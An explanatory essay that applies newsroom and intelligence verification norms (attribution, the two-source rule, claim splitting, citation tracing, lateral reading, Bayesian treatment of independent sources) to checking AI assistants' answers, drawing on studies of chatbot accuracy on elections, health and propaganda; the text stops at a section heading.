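# Checking what AI assistants say with the methods journalists and intelligence analysts use on sources

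## How journalists verify, and what kind of source an AI assistant is

Verification means finding out whether a statement is true before relying on it. Journalists do it before they publish, and intelligence analysts before they brief a minister or a general. Both depend on people who may be mistaken, badly placed or lying, and both professions have developed rules for dealing with that. Users of AI assistants now face a similar problem. An assistant is the product a person talks to, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It runs on a language model, a program that generates text. An assistant's answers on medicines, tax law or local history are often right, but the wrong ones usually read just as smoothly.

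The unit of checking is the claim, a single statement that can be true or false without the sentences around it, such as "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932." "It opened that year" becomes a claim only when the bridge and the year are named. A claim's provenance is where it came from, which for an assistant means the model's memory, a retrieved document, a calculation or an inference. Corroboration is support from a second source that did not get the claim from the first.

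Intelligence services have their own system of grading the source and the report separately. Journalism is easier to start with because newsrooms publish their rules, and researchers have spent years asking reporters how closely they follow those rules.

### What newsrooms ask of a reporter

Reuters' *Standards & Values*, the news agency's rules for its staff, puts closeness to the event first. A Reuters journalist or camera is generally the best source on what they saw or recorded. After that, a named source is usually preferable to an unnamed one, because people who give their names take responsibility for the information, although Reuters remains liable for what it publishes.

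Most news is still second-hand, and journalists handle second-hand facts by attributing them. The Associated Press (AP), the American agency, requires reporters to attribute any disputable fact that its own staff did not witness, gather or confirm. The attribution belongs in the same sentence as the fact, according to AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*. Attribution doesn't make the fact more reliable, but it shows readers whose word it rests on. Reuters also warns its staff that relaying a quote can change its wording. If a French politician gives an interview to an American newspaper, a translation of the printed quotes back into French will almost certainly be wrong, so the agency recommends fewer quotes and more reported speech.

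Journalists also ask how a source knows something. In *The Associated Press Statement of News Values and Principles* (2006), AP told its reporters to ask anonymous sources this and make sure that their knowledge was direct. Reuters staff also weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive. Reporters ask to see documents where they exist. In *How journalists verify information in their stories*, Burch (2025) describes asking people for their tax returns, medical records and private text messages during 18 years as a reporter.

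The remaining norms deal with the possibility of being wrong. Reuters reporters ask the people they write about for comment. When they pursue a story on their own initiative, they try to disprove it as well as prove it, and they say what they do not know. The agency corrects errors promptly and publicly.

### The two-source rule

The best-known norm is that a newsroom must not publish a fact on the word of one anonymous person. A second source with independent knowledge has to confirm it. For anonymous material, AP normally wants at least two sources that are independent of each other, and a manager must approve the use. Reuters is less strict and advises cross-checking wherever possible, since "two or more sources are better than one". AP's requirement applies to anonymous information. A newsroom can publish a fact without a second source if a named official states it on the record or a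 reporter witnesses it.

Both agencies accept a single anonymous source in rare cases. Reuters requires credible information from a trusted source with direct knowledge, and the story needs special authorisation. In 2006 AP told reporters to hold a story while they looked for further sources, but it made an exception for an authoritative figure whose information was so detailed that nobody could doubt its accuracy. At the American public radio network NPR (2025), only certain senior editors can approve anonymity, and they vet the source with the story's producers and reporters. Part of the safeguard is that someone other than the reporter decides.

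A case on the teaching site News Literacy Matters illustrates the rule. In September 2019, three Washington Post reporters wrote about a whistleblower's complaint concerning President Trump and a foreign leader. They relied on two former officials, explained why the two would not give their names, and described them in enough detail to show that they had access to the information. Adam Schiff, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, then confirmed on the record that the complaint existed. His confirmation added no support for what the officials said about its contents, which is a good reason to count the sources for each claim rather than for the whole story.

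It is harder to say how widely newsrooms follow the rule. In a 2005 AP survey of American newspaper editors, a quarter of the papers that responded barred anonymous sources altogether, and many others wanted at least one further source to back up an anonymous one, the Sun Journal reported. But the Canadian Journalism Foundation found the codes of several major news organisations imprecise on this point. It recalls the New York Times's coverage before the Iraq war, when a source with a strong interest in regime change fed the reporter Judith Miller stories about weapons of mass destruction. Many newsrooms whose policies describe confidential sources as rare also use them frequently, according to the Online News Association's *Confidential sources*.

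### What reporters do in practice

Ivor Shapiro, a journalism professor in Toronto, and three colleagues interviewed 28 Canadian journalists for *Verification as a Strategic Ritual* (2013), asking each how they had checked a particular story. Half had recently won an award for the story. The other half had written stories of similar length, which the researchers chose semi-randomly.

Poynter (2013) reported that nearly all the journalists asked sources to spell their names, but their other practices varied. Some recorded and transcribed their interviews, others rarely used a recorder, and some replayed recordings only if they had trouble hearing or feared a libel suit. They did not check what people said about their own lives, either because they saw no need or because they had no practical way to do it. They checked small facts that were easy to verify, but often left larger, less clear-cut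 claims unchecked unless those claims were defamatory.

The "ritual" of the title comes from the sociologist Gaye Tuchman, who used the phrase to describe objectivity in 1972. It means a practice that sets journalists apart from other communicators and so legitimises their role. Shapiro also called verification a "discipline of compromise" in an email that Hong (2013) quoted. Tom Rosenstiel, whose textbook with Bill Kovach had described the essence of journalism as a discipline of verification, did not feel refuted. He replied that the book had itself complained that reporters' routines were too individual and too loose. The study relied on journalists' own accounts of what they had done, a weakness the researchers acknowledged.

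Israeli researchers have studied the question with larger samples and a more rigorous method, the reconstruction interview, which Reich and Barnoy describe in *How News Become "News" in Increasingly Complex Ecosystems*. In these interviews, reporters explain step by step how they produced particular items that have just appeared, so the questions are about specific stories rather than general habits. Godler and Reich (2017), in *Journalistic evidence*, collected the cross-checks behind 847 items from print, radio, online and television news. They concluded that reporters systematically use "evidence of (sources') evidence". For example, a reporter who cannot get a company's accounts may still be able to establish that the source works in the accounts department and has the file.

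Barnoy and Reich (2019), in *The When, Why, How and So-What of Verifications*, compared items that reporters had verified with items they had not, and found that reporters decided what to verify by weighing risk and opportunity. They relied on their sources by default and checked when they met a "defeater", a belief or piece of evidence that counts against what the source said. Some of the checking was shallow, meant to lower risk or get technical details right, and ambitious investigation was rare.

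Later work is consistent with this. Reich and Barnoy's *Justifying the news* (2023) found that reporters relied on evidence beyond their sources' word in 42 percent of items. The share was significantly higher when the facts were disputed, publication was risky or the event was unscheduled. *Disagreements as a form of knowledge*, also by Reich and Barnoy, shows that reporters work harder to find out what happened when their sources contradict each other. *Trusting others* (2020) found that reporters could judge the credibility of a message separately from that of its source, but seldom did. On "autopilot", they judged only the source. They turned to the message itself in complicated cases, in a proportion close to a Pareto distribution, popularly called the 80/20 pattern.

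Interviews of this kind show when reporters check but not how many errors they catch, and many errors get through. In Maier's 2005 study, then the largest American accuracy study, sources found at least one factual error in nearly half of the regional newspaper stories they had contributed to. Including subjective errors raised the figure to 61 percent, Porlezza and Russ-Mohl report. The lower figure is safer to use because sources have their own views of what a story should have contained.

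Newsrooms, then, trust sources first and check when something looks wrong. This works fairly well when there is a warning sign, such as a nervous source, an odd detail or a rival's denial. An assistant's answers contain few such signs.

### How a model produces an answer

In August 2023, AP told its staff to treat any generative AI output as "unvetted source material" and to apply the agency's sourcing standards to it. A revision in July 2026 lets AP journalists use AI for early-stage research, translation, transcription and summaries. AI may not replace source verification or fact-checking, and a journalist must review all of its output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026).

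The term "source material" doesn't specify what kind of source an AI assistant is. Godler, Reich and Miller argue in *Social Epistemology as a New Paradigm for Journalism and Media Studies* that journalism studies lack robust concepts for algorithmic sources, so it helps to begin with how an assistant produces its answers.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

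p(next token | text so far)

Software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that developers set by training. They first train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Then they train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. A model's "memory" is the effect of this training on its parameters. A model can reproduce some passages word for word, but its parameters hold no dependable record of which document a fact came from.

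Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The Society of Professional Journalists last revised its code of ethics in" and gives the correct year, 2014, a probability of 0.8, with the other 0.2 spread over neighbouring years. If the software samples directly from those probabilities, about one run in five will give a wrong year, in a sentence as grammatical as the correct one. Many current models generate reasoning before they answer, which helps a good deal on hard problems, but that reasoning is also generated token by token.

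When web search is on, the model writes a search query, the search software returns pages, and the assistant adds text from them to the model's input before the model generates an answer. The probabilities then also depend on those pages, so an assistant can report events later than the model's training. The search may still turn up a poor page, the answer may garble a good one, or the model may fill a gap from its training, and the finished sentence may not show that any of this happened.

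A hallucination is a fluent false statement that has no support in the training text or the retrieved documents, such as a court case that no court heard or a quotation that nobody said. An assistant that accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake also makes a false claim, but the newspaper is at fault. In August 2026 somebody on Bluesky asked AP to ban the word "hallucinate" as "an inaccurate, industry-friendly term", as PetaPixel reported in *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026). The critic has a point about accuracy, because hallucination in a person is a disorder of perception, whereas a model generates false sentences by the same process as true ones.

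### Witness, reporter and analyst in one answer

A human source usually has one relation to the facts. For example, a neighbour saw the fire, a clerk has the file, or an economist is giving an opinion. An AI assistant can switch between all three within a paragraph. It acts like a witness when it answers from the model's memory, a reporter when it passes on a retrieved document, and an analyst when it draws a conclusion. These labels describe what a sentence is based on and imply nothing about whether the assistant has a mind.

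Suppose a user asks an assistant with web search whether the ethics code of American journalists is getting longer, and receives this invented answer:

The Society of Professional Journalists last revised its code of ethics in 2014. According to a September 2026 AP story, a new draft has 967 words, 73 more than the current code. Most of the added words are probably there to cover AI.

The date of the last revision has no source, and if the model produced it from memory, the assistant is a witness. Asking again would only produce more testimony from the same witness. The check has to go outside the conversation, to the society's own records or to a reporter who has consulted them. According to Noveck's (2026) AP story, *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*, the current revision is the first in 12 years, which points to 2014.

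For the word counts, the assistant is like a reporter relaying a document, so the user should open the document. Noveck gives both figures, 967 and 73, so the assistant relayed the story correctly. Anyone can check whether the story itself is correct by counting the words in the draft code.

The calculation in the closing sentence is correct, since the current code must have 894 words and 73 divided by 894 is 0.082, but the inference about AI does not follow. Although AI was the first reason for the revision, Noveck also mentions independent "creator journalists" and the public's falling trust in the media, and we can't tell from the reasons for a revision where the extra words went. Checking an analyst's inference means asking what else could be true given the same facts and what further evidence would decide between the possibilities. Here, that would mean comparing the two versions of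 the code.

A reader who checked only the citation would have found no problem with it, and might well have trusted the guess about AI too. *Trusting others* describes the same autopilot in reporters, who judge a source once and then accept what it supplies. This shortcut is reasonable with a press officer whose habits the reporter knows, but it works poorly for an answer whose provenance changes from sentence to sentence.

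### Where the comparison with a human source fails

An assistant is an unusual witness because it was not present at the events it describes. AP lets its staff leave out attribution for what they have witnessed, gathered or confirmed, but a model's memory meets none of those conditions. The nearest human parallel is a very well-read person who cannot say where he read something. Events within the session are a partial exception, because the software can log when the assistant runs a program or opens a web page, and a user with access to the log can inspect it.

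The model also faces no consequences in the conversation for a false answer. Reuters prefers named sources because they answer for what they say, and an official who misleads a reporter risks at least that the reporter won't call again. The company behind an assistant can lose customers and damage its reputation, but one false claim about a minor historical figure will probably do it no harm.

A measured track record could partly substitute for a reputation. Suppose the model gives a probability that each of its claims is right. The model is well calibrated if those probabilities match the share of claims that prove true, so about 90 of every 100 claims marked 90 percent should be correct. Judging calibration takes many answers, just as judging an informant's reliability takes more than one correct tip.

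A track record is a less reliable guide to an assistant than to a person, because assistants are less stable. The same question can bring different answers on two runs, because the software samples tokens and because search results change. A changed story is grounds for suspicion in a human witness, but some variation in an assistant's wording is normal. A year or a sum of money that changes between runs is a warning sign. A consistent answer can still be wrong, since a model may give a wrong year a probability near 1 and repeat it every time. Companies also replace the model behind a product, sometimes without changing the product's name, and one version's track record may not apply to the next. Anyone who quotes an assistant should at least note the date, the version and whether search was on.

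AP's exception for a single source who provides rich detail also doesn't work for AI assistants. Detail is persuasive in a person because inventing it takes effort and makes the person easier to contradict. A model can generate a page number or a middle name as easily as a vague phrase.

Asking how the source knows is the hardest norm to transfer to an AI assistant. A human source's answer gives a reporter something to check, such as a meeting, a memo or a colleague who was in the room. An assistant's answer is more generated text, which may or may not describe what happened inside the model. For example, a model asked how it added two numbers may describe carrying the one because textbooks explain addition that way, regardless of how the network computed the sum. Godler and Reich found that reporters look for evidence of their sources' evidence, and such an explanation alone doesn't provide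 it. Reporters can instead ask the assistant for a document and read it.

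## Splitting an answer into claims and tracing each to its origin

Before publication, fact-checkers at magazines such as The New Yorker mark everything in a piece that could be wrong. This includes names, dates and quotations, but also details such as the colour of a front door, and the facts on which an opinion is based. The writer hands over notes, recordings, documents and phone numbers, and the checker crosses out each marked item only after finding support for it.

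The marks help because people read for overall meaning. Someone who agrees with a paragraph's general point can easily miss a date in the middle of it, and underlining the date makes them decide whether to accept it. A user can mark up an assistant's answer in the same way, but has no folder of writer's notes to check it against. The closest equivalent is the answer's citations, but many sentences have none, and the model may not have used the cited sources to produce the sentences they follow.

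### Splitting by machine

Researchers who evaluate thousands of answers have a language model do the marking. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, trace the idea to FActScore, a 2023 method that breaks a model's output into "atomic facts" and checks them against Wikipedia. The score is a proportion:

factual precision = supported facts ÷ all facts in the answer

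SAFE, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, used Google Search instead of Wikipedia and had a model reason through several queries for each fact. Methods from this period usually treated all the evidence they retrieved as equally reliable.

Newer versions split answers more carefully. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, studied the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. They instructed a model to split compound sentences, replace pronouns with full names, drop headings and remove duplicates, which produced 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews. Two people checked the 1,379 claims from 100 overviews and found that only 24 were defective, but that the model had missed 273 facts. Its recall, the share of facts it extracted correctly, was therefore 1,355 ÷ (1,355 + 273), or 83 percent.

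The splitter seldom produced a bad claim, but it left out about one fact in six, and facts missing from the list don't get checked. Anyone who asks an assistant to split an answer should compare the list with the original text before using it.

Half of the 24 defective claims had the same fault: they made no sense on their own. Consider an invented answer to a voter in Alder County, which is also invented:

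The county clerk accepts postal ballots until 8 p.m. on election day. You don't need a witness to sign the envelope. The drop box outside the Main Street library is open all night. It took 4,100 ballots at the last election. Alder County introduced postal voting in 2018.

"It took 4,100 ballots" is useless without the name of the drop box. The opening sentence is more likely to mislead a checker because it looks complete. A search will turn up some clerk who accepts ballots until 8 p.m., and the checker will mark it as confirmed. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) points out that election rules differ between states, often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. The claim therefore needs the county and the year: "The clerk of Alder County accepts postal ballots for the November 2026 election until 8 p.m. on election day."

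Splitting can also remove an attribution. If an answer accurately reports that posts online accuse the clerk of burning ballots, a careless splitter produces the claim that the clerk burned ballots, and the checker marks a correct sentence as false. Vykopal and colleagues added a separate label, "Reported Claim", to prevent this. Splitting can also remove qualifications, as when "The drug reduced deaths by a third in patients over 65" becomes "the drug reduced deaths by a third". "Turnout rose because the county added drop boxes" may become two true claims, that turnout rose and that the county added drop boxes, leaving the doubtful causal link between them unchecked.

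Splitting an answer into claims won't reveal what the answer leaves out. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected Google's overviews for about 3,500 health questions in September 2026 and had a model grade them against physicians' lists of what a good answer should and should not contain. Missing content accounted for 89 percent of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and stated errors for 11 percent. Readers can check for omissions by deciding what a complete answer needs before they read the assistant's. De la Fuente and colleagues did this for their election test, compiling full answers from official sources before they graded any responses. A voter could first jot down "deadline, address, signature, identification".

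### What to check first

Few people have time to check every claim. Barnoy and Reich found that reporters choose what to verify by weighing risk and opportunity. A user can make the risk side explicit with a multiplication:

priority = chance that the claim is wrong × cost if it is wrong

The table applies the rule to the Alder County answer. All the numbers are invented. The penalty is 100 points for a lost vote, 10 for a wasted trip and 1 for a harmless mistake.

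| Claim about Alder County | Chance of error | Cost if wrong | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk accepts postal ballots until 8 p.m. on election day in 2026 | 0.20 | 100 | 20 |
| The envelope needs no witness's signature | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| The drop box outside the Main Street library is open all night | 0.30 | 10 | 3 |
| That drop box took 4,100 ballots at the last election | 0.40 | 1 | 0.4 |
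| The county introduced postal voting in 2018 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |

The claim about the 4,100 ballots is the most likely to be wrong, but it ranks fourth because believing it would harm no one. The witness claim ranks second even though it is probably right. A voter with time for two checks would look up the deadline and the witness rule, which together account for 25 of the 28.55 points, or 88 percent of the expected harm.

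The chances of error are guesses, but the order of the claims can stay the same even when the guesses are quite bad. The witness claim would have to be four times as likely to be wrong to match the deadline claim. Higher estimates are reasonable for local rules, exact figures, anything that changed recently and any sentence without a citation. The user usually knows better than the assistant how much harm an error would do. The rule works worst when somebody is wrongly sure of a claim and puts its chance of error near zero, so a claim is worth checking whatever the multiplication gives if a mistake would be irreversible, as with a wrong dose of a medicine.

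### From the citation to the original document

Tracing a claim begins with opening the link, a step many people skip. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The page has to exist and be the one described in the answer, not a newspaper's home page or an article with a similar headline.

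The next step is to check citation support, which is whether the cited document contains what the claim asserts. The checker finds the relevant passage and compares its subject, number, date, place and strength of wording with the claim's. In one example from Xu and colleagues, an overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. In another, an overview listed AXS as a place to buy Coachella festival tickets, though none of the cited pages mentioned that site.

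Overall, the cited pages failed to support 11.0 percent of the claims in that study. For 4.1 percent, the pages contradicted the claim or each other. For the other 7.0 percent, the text the researchers could retrieve didn't address the claim, though some of the missing facts may have been on parts of a page that the software couldn't read. But the grading was lenient in places. It accepted an end time for the 2026 Oscars although the only page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony.

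Agnoli and colleagues found much weaker support in health overviews. After correcting for their checking software's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7 percent of the cited statements they could test (95 percent confidence interval 45.3 to 68.6). In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8 percent of all statements.

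The studies behind the 11 percent and 43 percent failure rates used different questions and different checking software. The health questions were long and often complicated, while more than a third of the overviews in the earlier study were about sport. The size of the pieces being checked probably also helps explain the gap. Agnoli and colleagues' overviews averaged 283 words and about seven statements each, so many statements were long enough to hold several claims. If 11 percent of single claims lack support and a statement contains three of them, with independent errors, the chance that at least one lacks support is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30 percent. Rates of citation support from different studies are hard to compare unless the researchers split the text in the same way.

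A supported claim can still be false, because the document may be wrong or out of date. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's citations supported it and how it scored on accuracy and completeness (the correlation was 0.01). Overviews without citations scored about the same as the rest. The researchers couldn't determine why, but they suggest that the sources may have been out of date, that the model may have relied mainly on its memory, or that the system may have written the answer first and looked for matching pages afterwards. But the overviews lost most of their points for omissions, which citations can do little to prevent. The study also compared whole overviews, so it doesn't show whether an unsupported sentence is more likely to be false than a supported one.

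The next step is to find the document that the cited page relies on, because facts can change as they pass from one publication to another. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* correctly reported Xu and colleagues' finding that about 1 in 9 claims were unsupported. It added that a small fraction of these were fabricated and that the rest lacked citations. A reader could take this to mean that the overviews gave no source, but every overview in the study had at least one citation, and the usual problem was that the cited text didn't contain the claim.

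Suppose the assistant cites a local radio station in Alder County for the 8 p.m. deadline. The station's page exists and gives 8 p.m., so the citation supports the claim. But the page was published in 2024 and took the time from that year's clerk's notice, while the 2026 notice gives 5 p.m. A voter who checked only that the citation supported the claim, then arrived at 8 p.m., would be three hours late. If the assistant had also cited two local sites that copied the station, the voter would have three citations but only one origin, which is circular reporting.

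### Asking others about the publisher

Sometimes a claim traces back to a publisher the user has never heard of. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched historians, students and professional fact-checkers judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the site, looking at its design, references and "About" page. The fact-checkers left almost immediately and opened new browser tabs to find out what others said about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew called this lateral reading, and it works because a publisher doesn't control what others write about it.

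Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, built the habit into a routine called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotes and media to their original context. Following the steps in this order saves effort, because a user who learns from a minute's search that a site belongs to a lobbying group can look for better coverage instead of studying the site's arguments.

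Lateral reading is harder with an assistant's answer because the answer has no author. Opinions about OpenAI or Google are easy to find, but they reveal little about one sentence on ballot deadlines. Because the software generated the answer for one user, nobody else has reviewed it, complained about it or published a correction. A single paragraph may also combine a government notice, a newspaper article and a forum post without distinguishing them, while a web page would at least show a logo and a byline.

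The user therefore has to read laterally about the publisher behind each claim in the answer. If a claim has no citation, the user has no publisher to investigate and can only search for better coverage of the claim.

A claim attributed to a familiar publication still needs checking. The ratings company NewsGuard found that chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian propaganda lookalikes, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). NPR found a similar case in 2026. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point. The magazine had never reported it, but pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video impersonating Le Point. Meta AI did warn that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph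 of its answer. Le Point has a good reputation, so searching its site for the story would have been quicker and more useful than judging the magazine's reliability.

Assistants can do some lateral reading themselves. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Caulfield told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools when he looks for sources outside his expertise. He also recommends asking the assistant to go back over the evidence and try again, which he finds usually produces a better response. The second answer isn't independent confirmation of the first, but with search on, it may bring up documents that the user hasn't seen, and those are worth opening.

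### Field tests of assistants

Shortly before the November 2026 US midterm elections, McQue reported for NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). The Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, had put real voters' questions to seven AI products for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics in October were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline, causing them to miss it.

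Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared those answers with ones from the website and found them similar.

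Chatbots did better in a propaganda test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July and NPR published in August, debunking falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. The researchers took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the falsehood was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots, and NPR tried four search engines. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion.

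For the comparison with search, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated it. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and the AI summaries on search pages failed more often. The chatbots' lead is probably real, because a search engine could pass with a single good link, which a real user might not have clicked on. But NPR tested only 15 narratives, and it checked the gist of each answer rather than every sentence.

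De la Fuente and colleagues found the same apparent inconsistency between voting and propaganda results within a single test. In June 2026 their organisation, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, asked six models 20 questions for each of ten American states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen questions per state were ordinary questions about how to vote, and five were loaded ones about election controversies. In English, all six models refuted most of the false claims, and none affirmed more than 4 percent of them. Yet 29 percent of the English answers to ordinary questions were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, and 12 percent could have seriously misled a voter. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for the election.

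A likely explanation is the supply of documents. Well-known falsehoods attract fact-checks, which assistants can find and repeat. A county's rule about ballot envelopes may appear on only one official page, while older pages remain online. This fits a working paper, cited by NPR, in which Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich reports that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Users should therefore be more careful with dull local facts than with famous controversies, though most people's instinct is the opposite.

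The models again differed widely. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89 percent of the ordinary English questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84 percent, while the other four scored between 61 and 66 percent. The overall figure fell from 71 percent in English to 55 percent in Spanish. The researchers found no clear correlation between how a model cited sources and how accurate it was. They chose states with recent legal changes, litigation or controversy, so the error rates are probably higher than the national average. They also asked each question only once, although answers can change from one day to the next, which is the subject of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

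Forum AI found a higher error rate when it put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 13.9 percent in October, because a long answer has more chances to contain an error than a short one.

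Companies have since replaced the models tested in 2025, but some of the test methods are still useful. In the second half of that year, Vykopal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined. They wrote some prompts as a fact-checker would and others as a believer looking for confirmation. They measured separately whether the cited sites had a good reputation and whether the cited text supported the answer. The share of claims supported by the cited text ranged from 74 percent for Qwen Chat to 86 percent for Perplexity. Sites with poor reputations made up 0.7 to 2.3 percent of the rated sources, and the believer prompts raised that share slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-5.

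Qwen Chat rarely cited an unreliable site, but when it did, about 60 percent of the factual claims in the answer rested on such sites, a pattern the averages don't show. One bad citation is therefore a reason to check the other claims in the same answer. A high score for citation support also doesn't make a claim reliable if the supporting page is propaganda. In answers about the war in Ukraine, the researchers found about 130 citations of disinformation sources across the four assistants, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

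In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and a serious sourcing problem in 31 percent.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University had tested citations more directly in February of that year. Its researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The task was easy, since they had picked excerpts for which a Google search returned the original among its first three results. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. ChatGPT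 identified 134 articles wrongly but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses. For Grok 3, 154 of 200 citations led to error pages. Some tools cited copies on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the original article, so it is worth looking for the original even when the link works. The 2026 tests used different tasks, so they don't show how much rarer dead links have become.

Better documents can greatly improve an assistant's fact-checking. For *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), Matthew DeVerna of Stanford and three colleagues asked 15 models to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 political claims. They scored the models on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each rating equal weight. Models answering from memory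 scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning added only 0.06 on average, and web search helped some models more than others. When the researchers supplied relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's articles, the best combination's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because the summaries came from the organisation whose ratings the models had to predict. People had already investigated, and the models had to recognise and apply their verdict. Still, reading a good document is much easier for a model than finding one, so the voter in Alder County could paste the clerk's 2026 notice into the conversation, ask the assistant to answer from it alone, and then compare the answer with the notice.

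## What a second source adds

Three citations for Alder County's 8 p.m. deadline could all trace back to one radio station. They would be much better evidence if they came from three people who had separately read the clerk's current notice, but they would look the same on the screen.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

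odds after a report = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, 1 to 1, and a source would assert it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The source's report multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 4 ÷ 5, or 80 percent. A second, independent source of the same quality multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent.

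Two sources are independent here if a mistake by one doesn't make the other more likely to make the same mistake. Two people who watched a house burn down will agree because they saw the same fire, but that doesn't make them dependent. Even strangers can fail this test if they both relied on the same faulty map.

Suppose the second source repeats the first half the time and reports independently the other half. After the first source makes a claim, the second will also make it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if it is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The second report therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.5, raising them from 4 to 6, a probability of about 86 percent.

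| How often the second source copies | Its report multiplies the odds by | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 94% |
| A quarter of the time | 2.1 | 89% |
| Half the time | 1.5 | 86% |
| Nine times in ten | 1.07 | 81% |
| Always | 1 | 80% |

The table also covers a user who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that one page copied the other. That user should be 86 percent sure of the claim. Tracing the pages would raise that to 94 percent if they turned out to be independent, or lower it to 80 percent if one was a copy.

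The philosopher Alvin Goldman described the bottom row in a 2001 paper on how a layperson can choose between experts. If followers would repeat a guru's opinion whether or not it was true, their agreement adds no evidence for it, however many of them there are. Goldman argued that a second expert who is only partly independent still adds some evidence if she would be more likely to agree with the first if the claim were true than if it were false, for example because she checked some of the reasoning. David Coady replied in 2006 that even blind followers may have shown some skill in choosing whom to follow. For example, an editor who reprints a news agency's story unchecked has still chosen the agency, though that choice adds little for a reader who already knows the agency's record.

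Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose an event happened on one of eleven equally likely dates, and each source gives the right date with probability 0.8 and each of the ten wrong dates with probability 0.02. One report again leaves us 80 percent sure. If two independent sources name the same date, the probability that it is right is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 10 × 0.0004), or 99.4 percent, because two mistaken sources would seldom pick the same date. C. I. Lewis pointed out in 1946 that individually unreliable witnesses can make a detailed story very probable by telling it independently. The calculation fails when one wrong answer is especially likely. If the clerk's old notice gave 8 p.m., two careless people could easily both report 8 p.m. without consulting each other.

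### The Haldeman story

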